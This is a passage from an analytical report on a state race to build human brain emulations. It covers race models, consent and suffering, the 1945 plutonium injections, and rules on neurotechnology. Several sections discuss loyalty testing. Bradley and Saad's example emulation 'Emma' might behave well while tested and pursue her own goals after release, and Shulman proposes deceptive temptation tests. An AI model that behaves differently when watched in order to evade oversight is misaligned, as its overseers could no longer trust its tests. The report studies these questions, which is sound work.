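At an enmity of 0.5, making shortcuts 20 percent less dangerous raises the risk of disaster from 40 to 52 percent. Taking shortcuts is then less risky for the follower, so the leader has to cut its safety from 0.6 to 0.35 to stay ahead, which outweighs the improvement in the technology. The risk peaks at about 54 percent when $h$ is 0.77. By then the follower has dropped every precaution, so further improvement in the technology reduces the risk. The risk returns to 40 percent when $h$ is about 0.57, so in this example emulation would have to make shortcuts at least 43 percent less dangerous before racing became any safer.

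The effect is strongest between rivals who don't dislike each other much. With an enmity of 0.25, the original race is completely safe because neither side thinks winning is worth a disaster. Halving the danger of shortcuts removes that restraint and raises the risk to 35 percent. Bitter enemies benefit from any reduction in the danger because the follower has already given up on safety.

Human motives might make disasters less severe instead of less likely. That would also encourage racing, because enmity in this model is the loss from a rival's safe win divided by the loss from a disaster. Suppose a government would lose 50 from a rival's safe win and 100 from a disaster, so its enmity is 0.5. If emulations reduce the loss from a disaster to 80, enmity rises to 0.625. In the original model, the risk of disaster then rises from 40 to 52 percent, and the expected loss from disasters rises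 slightly, from 40 to 41.6. The expected loss would fall substantially only if disasters became much milder.

### Do other models find the same thing?

Risk compensation means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds this effect in a model where two states learn about a technology over time and choose when to use it. If the states are not yet using the most dangerous technologies, making those technologies safer can help less than expected, or even cause harm.

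Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a related model that the group developed with Robert Trager. In this model, too, safety improvements help most when competitors were already reckless. But the group thinks these improvements are very unlikely to increase overall risk in practice. It compares their usual effect to that of seatbelts and bicycle helmets, which still prevent injuries even if people take a few more risks when using them. Total risk rises only if the improvement applies at every level of performance and the model uses a particular kind of rule for deciding who wins.

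The extension above makes convenient assumptions on both points. It reduces the danger of every shortcut by the same proportion, and the winner depends only on the difference between capability and safety. Adding luck doesn't necessarily change the result. Under the rule that Emery-Xu and colleagues use, with two equally capable sides, an enmity of 0.5 and a decisiveness of 6, lowering $h$ from 1 to 0.8 raises the risk from 33 to 47 percent. With a decisiveness of 2, both sides choose complete safety at either value of $h$. But that rule also depends on a difference in scores, so it doesn't fully answer the objection. Racing would more likely cancel part of the benefit of a safer technology than all of it.

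Recent models of the AI race also let the sides slow down or stop. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If their technology gets ahead of the safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. Both firms race when that risk is low, but when it is high, a firm in the lead holds back even without a government forcing it to. In between, either outcome is possible. Fudenberg and Koh think it may be reasonable to apply the model to states. If so, it suggests that a safer technology could lead states to race when they would otherwise hold back. Secrecy would make restraint harder still, because a side could build up a larger lead before its rival could react.

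*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about two governments choosing between racing and pausing. If both think losing control of the technology would be bad enough, each has a selfish reason to pause, whatever the other does. If they are somewhat less afraid, both still prefer a joint pause, but each has to trust the other to pause too. A government that thought of emulations as ordinary people in a computer might not be afraid enough to consider pausing.

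Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, disagrees that fear holds racers back. He argues that once a race is under way, each side compares going first with going second, and a disaster would hurt it equally either way. The harm, however great, therefore does not affect its choice. If he is right, racers are already ignoring the danger, and a safer technology would be a clear improvement.

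The disagreement is mainly about whether one side can make a disaster less likely by holding back. In Tan's model it can't, because its rival will go ahead anyway. That could describe the last months of an emulation race, but not the decades before, when a government could slow down without letting its rival win immediately.

### Would loyal emulations raise enmity?

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that enmity can be high either because the sides are already rivals or because losing would greatly harm the loser's security. They doubt that the United States would have taken the same risks to build an atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. But even bitter rivals rarely take many risks to build a slightly better fighter jet, because coming second would do them little harm.

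The loyalty that is supposed to make emulations safe could make losing the race much worse. The loyal copies in Shulman's scenario would be less likely to turn on their own government but more dependable in a campaign against another country. In the model, loyalty reduces $h$ and increases $e$. If shortcuts became 20 percent less dangerous while enmity rose from 0.5 to 1, the risk of disaster would increase from 40 to 56 percent.

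This is a reason to fear any powerful technology that obeys its owner, including AI that developers had learned to control. Loyal emulations might not raise enmity at all compared with that kind of AI, but they would compared with an AI that nobody could control, because a rival building such an AI would have little chance of winning safely.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI, and that this makes racing more tempting when the risk of disaster is low. Defeat by a rival's emulations may also be easier to accept than destruction by AI, since a government might hope to negotiate with them or expect them to have some pity. If so, enmity would be lower and the race less reckless.

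But governments would probably care more about what loyal emulations could do for a rival than about whether those emulations might be merciful. Enmity could even exceed 1, if leaders thought permanent rule by an enemy was worse than a disaster that struck both countries. Armstrong and colleagues leave that case out of their model. A leader who felt that way would have no reason to let the rival win safely, and the country that was behind would take any gamble that gave it a chance of winning.

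### How safe are human motives?

Anna Salamon makes the case for human-derived minds in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman. She calls emulations a "relatively known quantity" compared with AI. They would have human values, and because they would behave more or less like people, others could prepare safeguards before the technology arrived. An AI designed from scratch might have almost any goals, and most of those goals would leave no room for humanity.

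She also argues that emulations could give the leader time to be careful. If a project were four years ahead and its emulations ran a thousand times faster than people, they would have 4,000 years of thinking time to design safe AI. But current chips could run an emulation at most about five times faster than a human thinks, so a four-year lead would give them no more than about 20 years.

Extra time would help a great deal. With $h$ at 0.8 and enmity at 0.5, doubling the lead from 0.3 to 0.6 reduces the risk of disaster from 52 to 4 percent. But a project building its first emulation has no emulations yet to help make it safer. Its emulations could help only with whatever it built next, and only if nobody stole them.

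Salamon herself lists several dangers. Emulated researchers could design AI faster than ordinary ones, so emulation would be a brief stage before AI. Experimenters could also alter emulated brains so heavily that the brains stopped being human in any useful sense. A state in a race would have strong reasons to use emulations in both ways.

Unaltered human motives would not be entirely reassuring either. People have ambitions and grudges, and they behave well partly because others can resist or replace them. An emulation that could copy itself, work without sleep and control important computers would be harder to resist or replace than any person in history. Human values make the worst outcomes of badly designed AI less likely, but an emulation that had them could still become a tyrant, as people have before. An emulation is probably safer than an equally powerful AI whose goals nobody understands,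 but it may not be safer than an AI that its developers have tested for years.

A race to build emulations might also produce neuromorphic AI first, which borrows general principles from the brain without copying anyone's. Eth reports that Bostrom considered neuromorphic AI less safe than either emulation or AI designed from scratch. It would draw on much of the same research as emulation, although Sandberg and the neuroscientist Randal Koene, according to Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, doubted that emulation research would help AI researchers very much.

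Suppose that, in the extended model, emulation has an $h$ of 0.2 and neuromorphic AI has an $h$ of 1, and neither side knows which its program will produce first. If the chances are even, the average $h$ is 0.6. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk of disaster is 42 percent, compared with 14 percent if the program were certain to produce an emulation. So a government could choose emulation because it seemed safer and still end up in a race slightly more dangerous than the original one.

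### What the models leave out

Nobody can measure $D$, $e$ or $h$ for a real emulation race, so the percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. Most of these models also assume that the sides are already competing, but a technology that looks safe might attract governments that would otherwise stay out. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more rivals usually make a race more dangerous.

Some safety measures would slow work on emulation, but others would take no extra time or would even save it. Testing a method on flies and mice, for example, would protect people and also show whether the method worked. A state that skipped those tests might waste years on a broken model. A hurried program would be most likely to drop precautions that don't improve the product, such as limits on copying.

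In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but in reality both sides would run risky experiments along the way. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race becomes more dangerous as the loser's choices have more effect on the risk of disaster, because each side then gets less of the benefit of its own caution. They also suggest that democracies fear disaster more than autocracies do, but find that a democracy takes more risks when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy.

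Rivals can also make deals. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes last without an outside enforcer. In emulation, a leading country might offer brain maps and medical methods to a rival that agreed not to run human emulations. The leader would need to be able to tell whether its rival was keeping its word, which would be hard if the rival ran emulations in an ordinary AI data center.

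The model's payoffs also leave out the emulated people. A disaster counts only because it hurts the governments in the race. If a shortcut made thousands of emulations suffer but left them able to work, both governments could count the result as a safe win.

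## Which safety and ethics steps would a hurried program skip?

A hurried program would probably keep the steps that make emulations work and drop those that protect only the animals and people it uses. It would be especially likely to skip informed consent, because a secret program can't tell donors what it wants their brains for.

| Stage | Step at risk | Why skip it? | Would the state need it anyway? |
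|---|---|---|---|
| Animal emulations | checking them against real animals | takes months | yes, but not the outside check |
| Animal emulations | limiting possible suffering | complicates experiments | no |
| Scanning a person | informed consent | donors would learn the secret | no |
| First human emulations | testing for damage and distress | failures occupy costly chips | damage yes, distress only if it affects work |
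| Routine use | limits on pausing, copying and deleting | shrinks the workforce | no |
| Routine use | humane surroundings | takes design work and computing | partly |
| Throughout | securing scans and computers | slows researchers | yes against outsiders, less against its own staff |

### Mice that might feel pain

Anders Sandberg expects researchers to start with animals whose nervous systems are well understood, such as pond snails and fruit flies, then move on to mice, according to Inverse's *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One*. A state would probably follow the same order but might cut each stage short. It could accept a mouse emulation that behaved well for an hour without checking whether it still did after a month of learning. It couldn't ask an outside laboratory to repeat the test, because that would reveal the program.

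Nobody knows whether an emulated mouse would feel anything. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes a principle of analogy. Under this principle, researchers should assume that an emulation could have "the same mental properties as the original system" (quoted in BioEdge) and treat it accordingly. If pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching an emulated mouse's tail. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems.

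The principle is quick to apply, so a hurried program would be less likely to skip it. A laboratory wouldn't need a theory of consciousness, because it already has rules for real mice and could extend them to emulated ones from the first day. But those rules were written for animals that can't be copied. If a test distresses a mouse for an hour, running it on a thousand copies at once could cause a total of about six weeks of distress. The principle would also do little for emulated flies, since researchers can do almost anything to real ones.

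Simulated painkillers would make an emulation harder to validate. Researchers judge an emulation by comparing it with a real animal, and a mouse that feels no pain behaves differently. They could compare it with real mice on painkillers, but they would still need to know whether the emulation worked without them. A team with a deadline would be tempted to remove the painkillers.

Better evidence about whether emulations are conscious and feel pain may also come too late. Sandberg thinks people may have to build a human emulation and ask it before they can make progress on the question. By then a program would have finished most of its work on mice.

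### Consent to a scan that destroys the brain

Scanning a human brain in enough detail would probably destroy it. Live Science's account of Sandberg's paper compares scanning a living volunteer to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. A program could use the brain of someone already dead, but a person who left their brain to dementia research did not agree to let a government run a copy of their mind. Getting informed consent would mean revealing the plan to every possible donor, including those who refused. A secret program would more likely ask for consent only to "advanced brain mapping".

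Even an honest program could not tell donors whether they would survive. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving brains, asked whether emulation could be a genuine revival. One respondent pointed out that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about surviving this way would, by definition, be enthusiastic too. An emulation's gratitude would therefore not prove that the donor had survived, though officials might treat it as proof that they had done nothing wrong.

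The survey also notes that donors who believe the emulation will be them have more reason to worry about who will control the computer. These donors are probably the people most willing to volunteer.

### Eighteen patients and a secret metal

The Manhattan Project's doctors faced a similar consent problem when they needed human subjects for research on a classified substance. In August 1944 a vial burst in the face of Don Mastick, a 23-year-old chemist at Los Alamos, and he swallowed some plutonium. Louis Hempelmann, the laboratory's health director, pumped his stomach but couldn't tell how much was left in his body. Workers who had swallowed radium while painting watch dials had later developed bone cancer, so the danger was real. Doctors wanted to give people a known dose of plutonium and measure how much they excreted, so they could use the results to estimate how much a worker had absorbed.

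The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which President Clinton set up in the 1990s, reconstructed the events that led to a plutonium injection in 1945. In March of that year, urine tests suggested that some Los Alamos workers might have reached or passed a proposed safety limit of one microgram of plutonium. Hempelmann recommended injecting a hospital patient with plutonium. About two weeks later, on April 10, a doctor at Oak Ridge injected Ebb Cade, a 53-year-old construction worker who had broken an arm and a leg in a car accident.

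Cade's dose was 4.7 micrograms. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Human Radiation Experiments* (2017) recounts that doctors waited five more days to set his bones so they could take samples, and pulled 15 of his teeth. A doctor who said he gave the injection later reported that nobody had obtained Cade's consent.

By July 1947 doctors had injected 18 patients with plutonium, 11 of them in Rochester, three in Chicago, three in California and one at Oak Ridge. Government investigators examined 16 of the patients' charts in 1974. They found evidence of consent in only one, the chart of the only patient injected after a new rule required consent.

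Secrecy made it easier to avoid asking patients for consent. Doctors couldn't tell them that the injection contained plutonium, which was classified, but ACHRE argues that they could have said it was an experiment and would not help. Stafford Warren, the project's medical director, excluded notes on the experiments from the patients' medical charts. Eda Charlton's hospital record doesn't mention her injection, although doctors continued to study her and she lived until 1983. Albert Stevens was injected after doctors wrongly diagnosed him with terminal stomach cancer. He lived another 21 years, and nobody told him or his family that he had never had cancer.

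Wartime urgency explains why the injections began, but not why they continued for almost two years after the war or why officials stayed silent about them for so long afterward. In an April 1947 memorandum, the Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over from the Manhattan Project, advised against publicity because of public opinion and possible lawsuits. The commission required consent for future experiments but kept the old ones secret. In 1973, government-funded researchers re-examined surviving patients without telling them the real reason.

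The doctors did take some care. They chose doses too small to make anyone ill immediately, and those in Chicago, who used the highest doses, selected only patients who seemed to be dying. The research also succeeded in producing a method that doctors still use, with small changes, to monitor plutonium workers.

Asking for consent might not have delayed the research much. ACHRE found that people had written to the commission offering to take part in radiation experiments. In a related polonium study at Rochester, patients reportedly volunteered after doctors explained the general problem. ACHRE concluded that the plutonium injections were unethical and that researchers could have achieved the same goals in an acceptable way.

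An emulation program would have the same excuse for not asking its subjects, who would have less chance of escape. Cade suddenly discharged himself from the hospital shortly after doctors set his bones, which an emulation could not do.

### The first person to wake up

Sandberg warns that early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations, and that the makers would have a duty to look after them. At $40,000 an hour, running one damaged emulation for a year would cost about $350 million and tie up thousands of chips that the program needed for its next attempt. Pausing it would take only a few petabytes of storage. Pausing would be better than deletion if somebody intended to repair the emulation, but it couldn't object to a delay while paused. Sandberg is unsure whether scientists could ethically store a damaged emulation while they tried to make a better one.

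Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company building an emulation called Emma from the averaged brain scans of thousands of volunteers. At first she is incoherent. Later her mind resembles that of a person in a dream or psychosis, and she thinks clearly only after millions of subjective years of trial and error. They doubt that anyone could reliably detect suffering in brain states no ordinary human has ever had. They add that the company has an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering rather than suffering itself.

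A state would have an incentive to look for damage, because a confused emulation can't do useful work, but it might treat distress as a problem only when performance suffered. If engineers adjusted the emulation until it stopped complaining, they might have relieved the distress or only removed their best evidence of it.

Today's computers could not run Emma's full ordeal. One stage of her training takes about 10 million subjective years, which the company fits into just under two calendar years. If all the world's AI chips ran 2,000 emulations at five times natural speed, they would produce 10,000 subjective years each year, so that stage would take a thousand years. A hurried program with similar hardware would have to make far fewer attempts and put emulations to work with more faults uncorrected.

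### Can it be wrong to make an emulation obedient?

Bradley and Saad argue that some safety measures would themselves mistreat an emulation. In their example, a company tests an emulation named Emma. If she knows she is being tested, she can behave well until her release and then pursue her own goals. The company therefore tricks her into thinking she has escaped, offers her chances to copy herself or attack her enemies, and erases her memory when she chooses badly. It also alters her mind until she stops having unwanted thoughts. Shulman's proposal to put emulations through staged temptations relies on the same kind of deception.

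Bradley and Saad identify ten likely wrongs. The company creates Emma for its own purposes, destroys copies of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her and watches her constantly. It also exploits her labor, confines her, stunts her abilities and denies her any political voice. Bradley and Saad argue that anyone who wants to build such a mind should first explain how to avoid or justify each of these wrongs. They don't think Emma's case is typical, or that it's impossible to make emulations safe without wronging them.

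Consent would be hard to get. Emma can't agree in advance to the process that makes her able to agree, and she can't give informed consent to tests that work only if she is deceived. Giving her pleasure afterward might reduce the harm, but she would still have been wronged, and it would not help copies the company had already deleted. Some philosophers suggest creating minds that sincerely want to serve. Bradley and Saad reply that nobody could write such wishes into an emulation from the start, so its makers would still have to manipulate it into having them.

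The objection holds even if it's uncertain whether emulations are conscious. They consider it reasonable to give Emma at least a 50 percent chance of having moral interests, but think even a 1 percent chance would require a justification. At 1 percent, a program running 2,000 emulations would take a 1 in 100 chance of mistreating 2,000 people. Few governments would openly accept that risk for ordinary citizens.

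A state in a race would probably justify skipping these steps by saying that a crueler rival would otherwise win. Bradley and Saad call this reasoning "perversely self-fulfilling", because every developer that acts on it gives the others more reason to do the same. They concede that the ethics of technological races is difficult. The excuse would be stronger with good evidence that a crueler rival was close behind, but a government could also use it when the rival existed only in rumors.

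A program that skipped deceptive tests would spare its emulations some mistreatment, but it would know less about whether they were dangerous, which would increase the risk to everyone else. A slower program could look for tests that worked without deception.

### Copies, pauses and pretend vacations

Sandberg thinks some deletions would be less bad than death. If an emulation is destroyed and restored from yesterday's backup, it loses one day of memories. A program could use this to justify deleting copies freely, but the argument works only if someone keeps the backup and eventually runs it. Bradley and Saad ask who would decide when to save a copy, and what would stop someone from deleting the backups later.

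Limits on deleting copies would be expensive to follow. If every copy had to be kept running, a program would have to keep paying for each one it made for a short job, as in Shulman's scenario.

A hurried program might take more care over an emulation's surroundings, at least on the surface, because an emulation with no sensations or company would be unlikely to work well. But pleasant surroundings could also deceive the emulation. Emma does many office tasks best when she believes that she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a nice vacation, so the company gives her that belief instead of the vacation. According to Gizmodo, Sandberg has also asked whether emulations should have a right to run in real time, so that they can take part in ordinary society. A state would more likely choose whatever speed suited the work.

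Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, argues that protecting emulations depends more on institutions than on the kindness of individual scientists. He defines extreme vulnerability as needing something that only one other party can provide and is free to withhold. He therefore prefers several competing institutions to one central authority. An emulation in a secret state program would fit his definition almost perfectly, and a race between states wouldn't provide the competition he wants, because a mistreated emulation could not move to the rival country.

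### Locked computers and closed science

Whoever controls the computer running an emulation could erase, alter or copy the emulation without being detected. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argue that the wider danger also depends on computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their processors, but it is more likely to upset the balance between countries if processing power is easy to steal, since a thief could use that power to run a workforce of emulations.

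Eckersley and Sandberg's advice on openness also depends on whether computers can be secured. If they can, openness presumably helps because more people can find mistakes and no single group controls the technology. If they can't, anyone able to steal the necessary machines could use the published methods. Eckersley and Sandberg lean toward openness because they see some reason to think computers can be secured.

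They also think emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, while processors are still slow, because its effects would be more gradual. With less confidence, they suggest scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, so that more emulations would exist at the start. These two considerations could conflict if brain modeling is the last bottleneck. Computers would be fast by then, making the effects more sudden, but scientists might also have many scanned brains ready to emulate.

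A secret program would lose outside review. Independent scientists could not check its animal tests, and independent doctors could not look for distress. Secrecy would not guarantee security either, as Soviet spies at Los Alamos showed. By 2026 AI had made it easier to find flaws in software, which helps both attackers and defenders, and nobody knows which side will have the advantage once there is an emulation worth stealing. A closed program would be safe from distillation, though, because outsiders couldn't question its emulations.

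An emulation's size would offer some protection against theft. Sending three petabytes over a 10-gigabit connection would take about four weeks, long enough for an alert operator to notice. But an insider could copy the data onto a hundred large hard drives and load them into a car.

Even a hurried state would have strong reason to guard against such thefts. It would have less reason to protect emulations from its own staff, for example by recording every change to an emulation's mind and requiring two people to approve a deletion. Those records could later be used as evidence against the people in charge.

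### What a state would test anyway

Even a state in a race would do some testing, because a badly flawed emulation would be useless to it. An emulated engineer who forgets instructions or panics at random can't design weapons. Skipping animal tests to save money would also make very little sense. Wasting a month of a human emulation's time would cost about $29 million. A mouse's brain is roughly a thousandth the size of a human's, so a mouse emulation might cost $40 an hour, and the same money would run one for about 80 years.

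The state would also test an emulation's loyalty thoroughly, since it would not want to give control of its laboratories or weapons to one that might turn on it. Many of these tests would protect the public as well, but they might not protect people the government wanted the emulation to harm, and they would not protect the emulation from the government.

Competence is an even weaker guide to an emulation's welfare. Employers treat workers decently partly because miserable people slow down, fall ill or quit. A program could avoid most of those problems by restarting an emulation every day from the same state, saved on a good morning, without making its life any better. The emulation might pass every test of its work and still be suffering by the end of the day.

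Some of the neglected protections would take very little time. A program could be honest with donors when asking for their consent, store damaged emulations instead of deleting them, and give a doctor with security clearance the power to stop a run. The doctors who injected patients with plutonium could have asked for volunteers too. It would be difficult to get hurried officials to appoint someone who could delay them.

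## Could rules on neurotechnology hold a race back?

Officials are more likely to accept a rule that would slow them down if they are asked before they are in a hurry. Governments have begun to write rules for neurotechnology, which covers tools that read, influence or imitate the nervous system. But these rules are meant mainly to protect patients and people who buy brain-reading headsets, and none would do much to stop a state that wanted to emulate people in secret.

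| Instrument | Covers emulation? | Binds states? | Reaches military work? | Who checks? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD recommendation, 2019 | definition includes "emulate", but the purpose is health | no | not mentioned | an OECD committee, within five years and then at least every ten | none |
| Chile's constitution, 2021 | only brain activity and information from it | yes, Chile | no exemption in the amendment | courts, if somebody sues | court orders |
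| China's ethics guidelines, 2024 | no, only brain-computer interfaces | no | not mentioned | research ethics committees | none of their own |
| UNESCO recommendation, 2025 | a donor's brain data, probably not a running emulation | no | favors "peaceful use" | governments report on themselves | none |
| US MIND Act, proposed in 2025 | no, only neural data | would mainly order a study | perhaps, through guidance for federal agencies | undecided | none |

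### How close do the rules come to emulation?

The oldest of these texts is the only one known to use the word "emulate". It is the *Recommendation of the Council on Responsible Innovation in Neurotechnology* (2019) from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. It defines neurotechnology as devices and procedures used to "access, monitor, investigate, assess, manipulate, and/or emulate" the neural systems of human beings. The word may have been meant to cover implants that imitate damaged tissue, since the Recommendation's stated purpose was innovation for health. The short definition on the OECD's current page on the subject, *Responsible innovation*, leaves the word out.

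Even read broadly, the OECD text applies only to making an emulation from someone's brain. It would not protect the emulation afterward, because an emulation is not a natural person.

The members of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted their recommendation in November 2025. According to a brochure by UNESCO's Canadian, German and British commissions, it covers devices, systems and procedures that interact with the human nervous system. A running emulation doesn't interact with anybody's nervous system, so it probably falls outside that definition. But the recommendation also covers neural data, which includes information about the nervous system's structure, so it applies to a human connectome. Governments are supposed to require explicit consent or "a legal basis" before anyone collects such data. A state that wanted brain scans without consent could pass a law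 to create that legal basis.

UN News' *Mind over machine* (2025) describes UNESCO's recommendation on neurotechnology as non-binding guidance that countries can base their own policies on. The recommendation could still lead to binding law. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* notes that the EU's AI Act drew partly on UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI. However, the United States has announced that it will leave UNESCO at the end of 2026, and China does not belong to the OECD.

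China's guidelines, from February 2024, cover only research on brain-computer interfaces. They favor devices that restore lost abilities, urge caution about enhancement, and require researchers to get approval from an ethics committee. The MIND Act, an even narrower American proposal, would have the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, study how companies use neural data. Three Democratic senators introduced the bill in September 2025. It seems never to have left committee, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

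Several of these rules might not cover a scan of a dead donor's brain. Chile's amendment and the MIND Act protect information about brain activity, and a dead brain has no activity. US rules on human research define a human subject as a living individual. The OECD's protections for brain data apply only when the person is identifiable, so they might not cover a program that pooled scans from many donors into one generic emulation.

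### What could a court do?

Chile's amendment is the only one of the five that legally binds a government. Its text, published in the country's official gazette (Diario Oficial, 2021), requires the law to regulate the use of science and technology on people and to give special protection to brain activity and the information that comes from it.

Guido Girardi, a former senator who had helped propose the amendment, soon used it against Emotiv, an American company whose Insight headset records the brain's electrical activity. According to Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino in *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity*, he complained that he couldn't export his own recordings without paying for a better account, and that Emotiv kept users' data for research even after they closed their accounts. Emotiv replied that he had agreed to its terms and that the research data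 was anonymous. In August 2023 the Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data.

The ruling had consequences for Emotiv, but Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* shows that it left much unsettled. The court told Chile's public health agency to look into the Insight headset. In 2024 the agency concluded that the headset was not a medical device, because Emotiv sold it for research and personal use, so the agency's ordinary powers did not apply. A bill with detailed rules had passed the Senate but was still before the Chamber of Deputies in April 2026. Some lawyers think ordinary privacy law could have produced much of the same result.

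Girardi could sue because he knew he had worn the headset and knew who had his data. A family that thought it had given a relative's brain to dementia research would not know it had a reason to sue. If the family did find out, the court's usual remedy would be to order the data deleted, which protects a headset user's privacy but might kill somebody if the data is an emulation.

### A weapons treaty without inspections

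UNIDIR's *Innovations Dialogue 2025* (2026), a conference report from the UN's disarmament research institute, finds that efforts to govern neurotechnology have not yet considered its military use. The UK National Commission for UNESCO (2026) lists military and security uses among the risks of misuse, but identifying these risks falls far short of inspecting laboratories.

The Biological Weapons Convention went much further on paper. Since 1975 it has banned its members, now nearly 190 countries, from developing, making or stockpiling germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. Because the ban depends on purpose instead of a list of germs, it also covers new ones. It would not cover emulations, because they are software.

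The convention has never had inspectors. Countries spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, against the United States, and the Council turned it down. Members also agreed in 1986 to exchange annual reports on their laboratories, but only about half do. UNIDIR suggests that states should voluntarily report neurotechnology research with military potential, but the convention's record gives little reason to expect that most would.

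Richard Nixon gave up America's biological weapons in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed. The United States didn't need them because it had nuclear weapons, and it didn't want to help poorer countries get a cheap alternative. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly expanded its program through Biopreparat. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have convinced him otherwise.

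A ban on emulation would have the same weakness, because a laboratory that maps brains for medicine looks like one that maps them for the state. Its scope might be a worse weakness. Nobody would want to outlaw connectomes or models of diseased brain tissue, so a treaty would probably ban only running human emulations. A state could then legally finish nearly all the work and break the treaty only at the end, inside a data center where satellites could not detect the violation.

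The skills needed for emulation are rarer than those needed for biological weapons, which would help rules hold back a race. Many countries have people who can grow dangerous bacteria, but very few people can map a brain, and nobody can currently turn a map into a working mind.

### Why has nobody cloned a person?

The norm against cloning people has been more successful, although the law behind it is weaker. In November 1997, nine months after scientists announced Dolly the sheep, UNESCO's members adopted a non-binding declaration that countries should not permit reproductive cloning, which means creating a child who is a genetic copy of someone else. The UN then tried to negotiate a treaty, but governments could not agree whether it should also ban cloning embryos for medical research. In 2005 the General Assembly settled for another non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions.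 Britain and many other countries have made reproductive cloning a crime, but the United States has never passed a federal ban.

No one is known to have cloned a human being, even though Chinese scientists announced in 2018 the first monkeys cloned by the method used to clone Dolly the sheep. In 2002, a company called Clonaid claimed to have produced a cloned baby, but it never offered proof.

The declarations probably explain only part of the restraint on human cloning. Most cloned embryos die, and any doctor who tried to clone a person could expect dead or sick babies, disgrace and perhaps prison. Couples who want children usually have better options. Cloning would also be a very slow way to copy a talented engineer, since the clone would take more than twenty years to grow up and might choose a different career.

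One scientist broke a similar norm when he saw something to gain. In 2018 He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of embryos that became twin girls, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Most of his colleagues were appalled, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. The punishment may have discouraged others, but it came after the girls were born.

Emulation today has much in common with cloning. It makes people uneasy about what a person is, early attempts might produce damaged minds, and states have a better option in AI. These conditions would change if emulation worked well. An emulated engineer could start work on the first day with an adult's skills, and a government could make more copies whenever it had the chips. Governments would then have a stronger reason to build emulations than Nixon had to keep biological weapons, and a ban would be at least as hard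 to verify as the ban on those weapons.

So the cloning comparison gives some hope for a rule that countries adopt soon, while emulation is still useless to them, but much less reason to think the rule would hold once emulation became useful.

### Could international AI rules cover emulations?

Two proposals from November 2026 might offer a quicker route than a treaty on brains. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres wants a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposes a "Manchester Compact" in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Britain will promote it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes the United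 States and China.

Governments haven't yet negotiated the details of either one, so whether they cover emulations will depend on how the drafters define AI. For example, an emulation would arguably fit the EU AI Act's broad definition of an AI system, which is a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as decisions. But the Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models are written for models trained on a computer. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. An emulation would get most of its abilities from a brain that learned them over decades, rather than from training on a computer.

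A regulator could count what the emulation learns after it starts running. At the $10^{19}$ operations a second that Zanichelli and colleagues estimate for a human brain, it would pass the threshold in

$$\frac{10^{25}}{10^{19}} = 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 12\ \text{days}.$$

A developer could argue that this counts as use rather than training. The Act also would not cover the most worrying case, because it exempts systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes.

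Rules about chips would avoid most of this argument. One draft treaty on superintelligence would require monitoring of every cluster of more than about 16 H100 chips, whatever the chips were running. A human emulation would need at least 10,000 H100s. But a state could hide a cluster of that size with some luck, and inspectors would still have to tell an emulation from a permitted AI model.

Burnham's first principle also raises the problem of who counts as human. If a treaty requires humans to oversee AI, a government might claim that an emulation of one of its generals is a human and let it supervise a million AI agents. The same government could tell a court that the emulation is software and has no right to refuse the work. Negotiators could prevent this with two short clauses, one counting emulations as AI for the purposes of control and one leaving open whether they have rights.

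### Would early rules bind only the cautious?

UNIDIR argues that governments should act before neurotechnology becomes "subject to a race for investment". The argument is stronger for emulation than for headsets, because emulation has almost no industry to lobby against a rule and no government is known to be planning a program that a rule would force it to cancel. In *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech*, Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues (2025) have already proposed pausing such implants until researchers properly understand how they affect the mind. If the pause also applied to research, it would stop an emulation program from putting electrodes into healthy volunteers.

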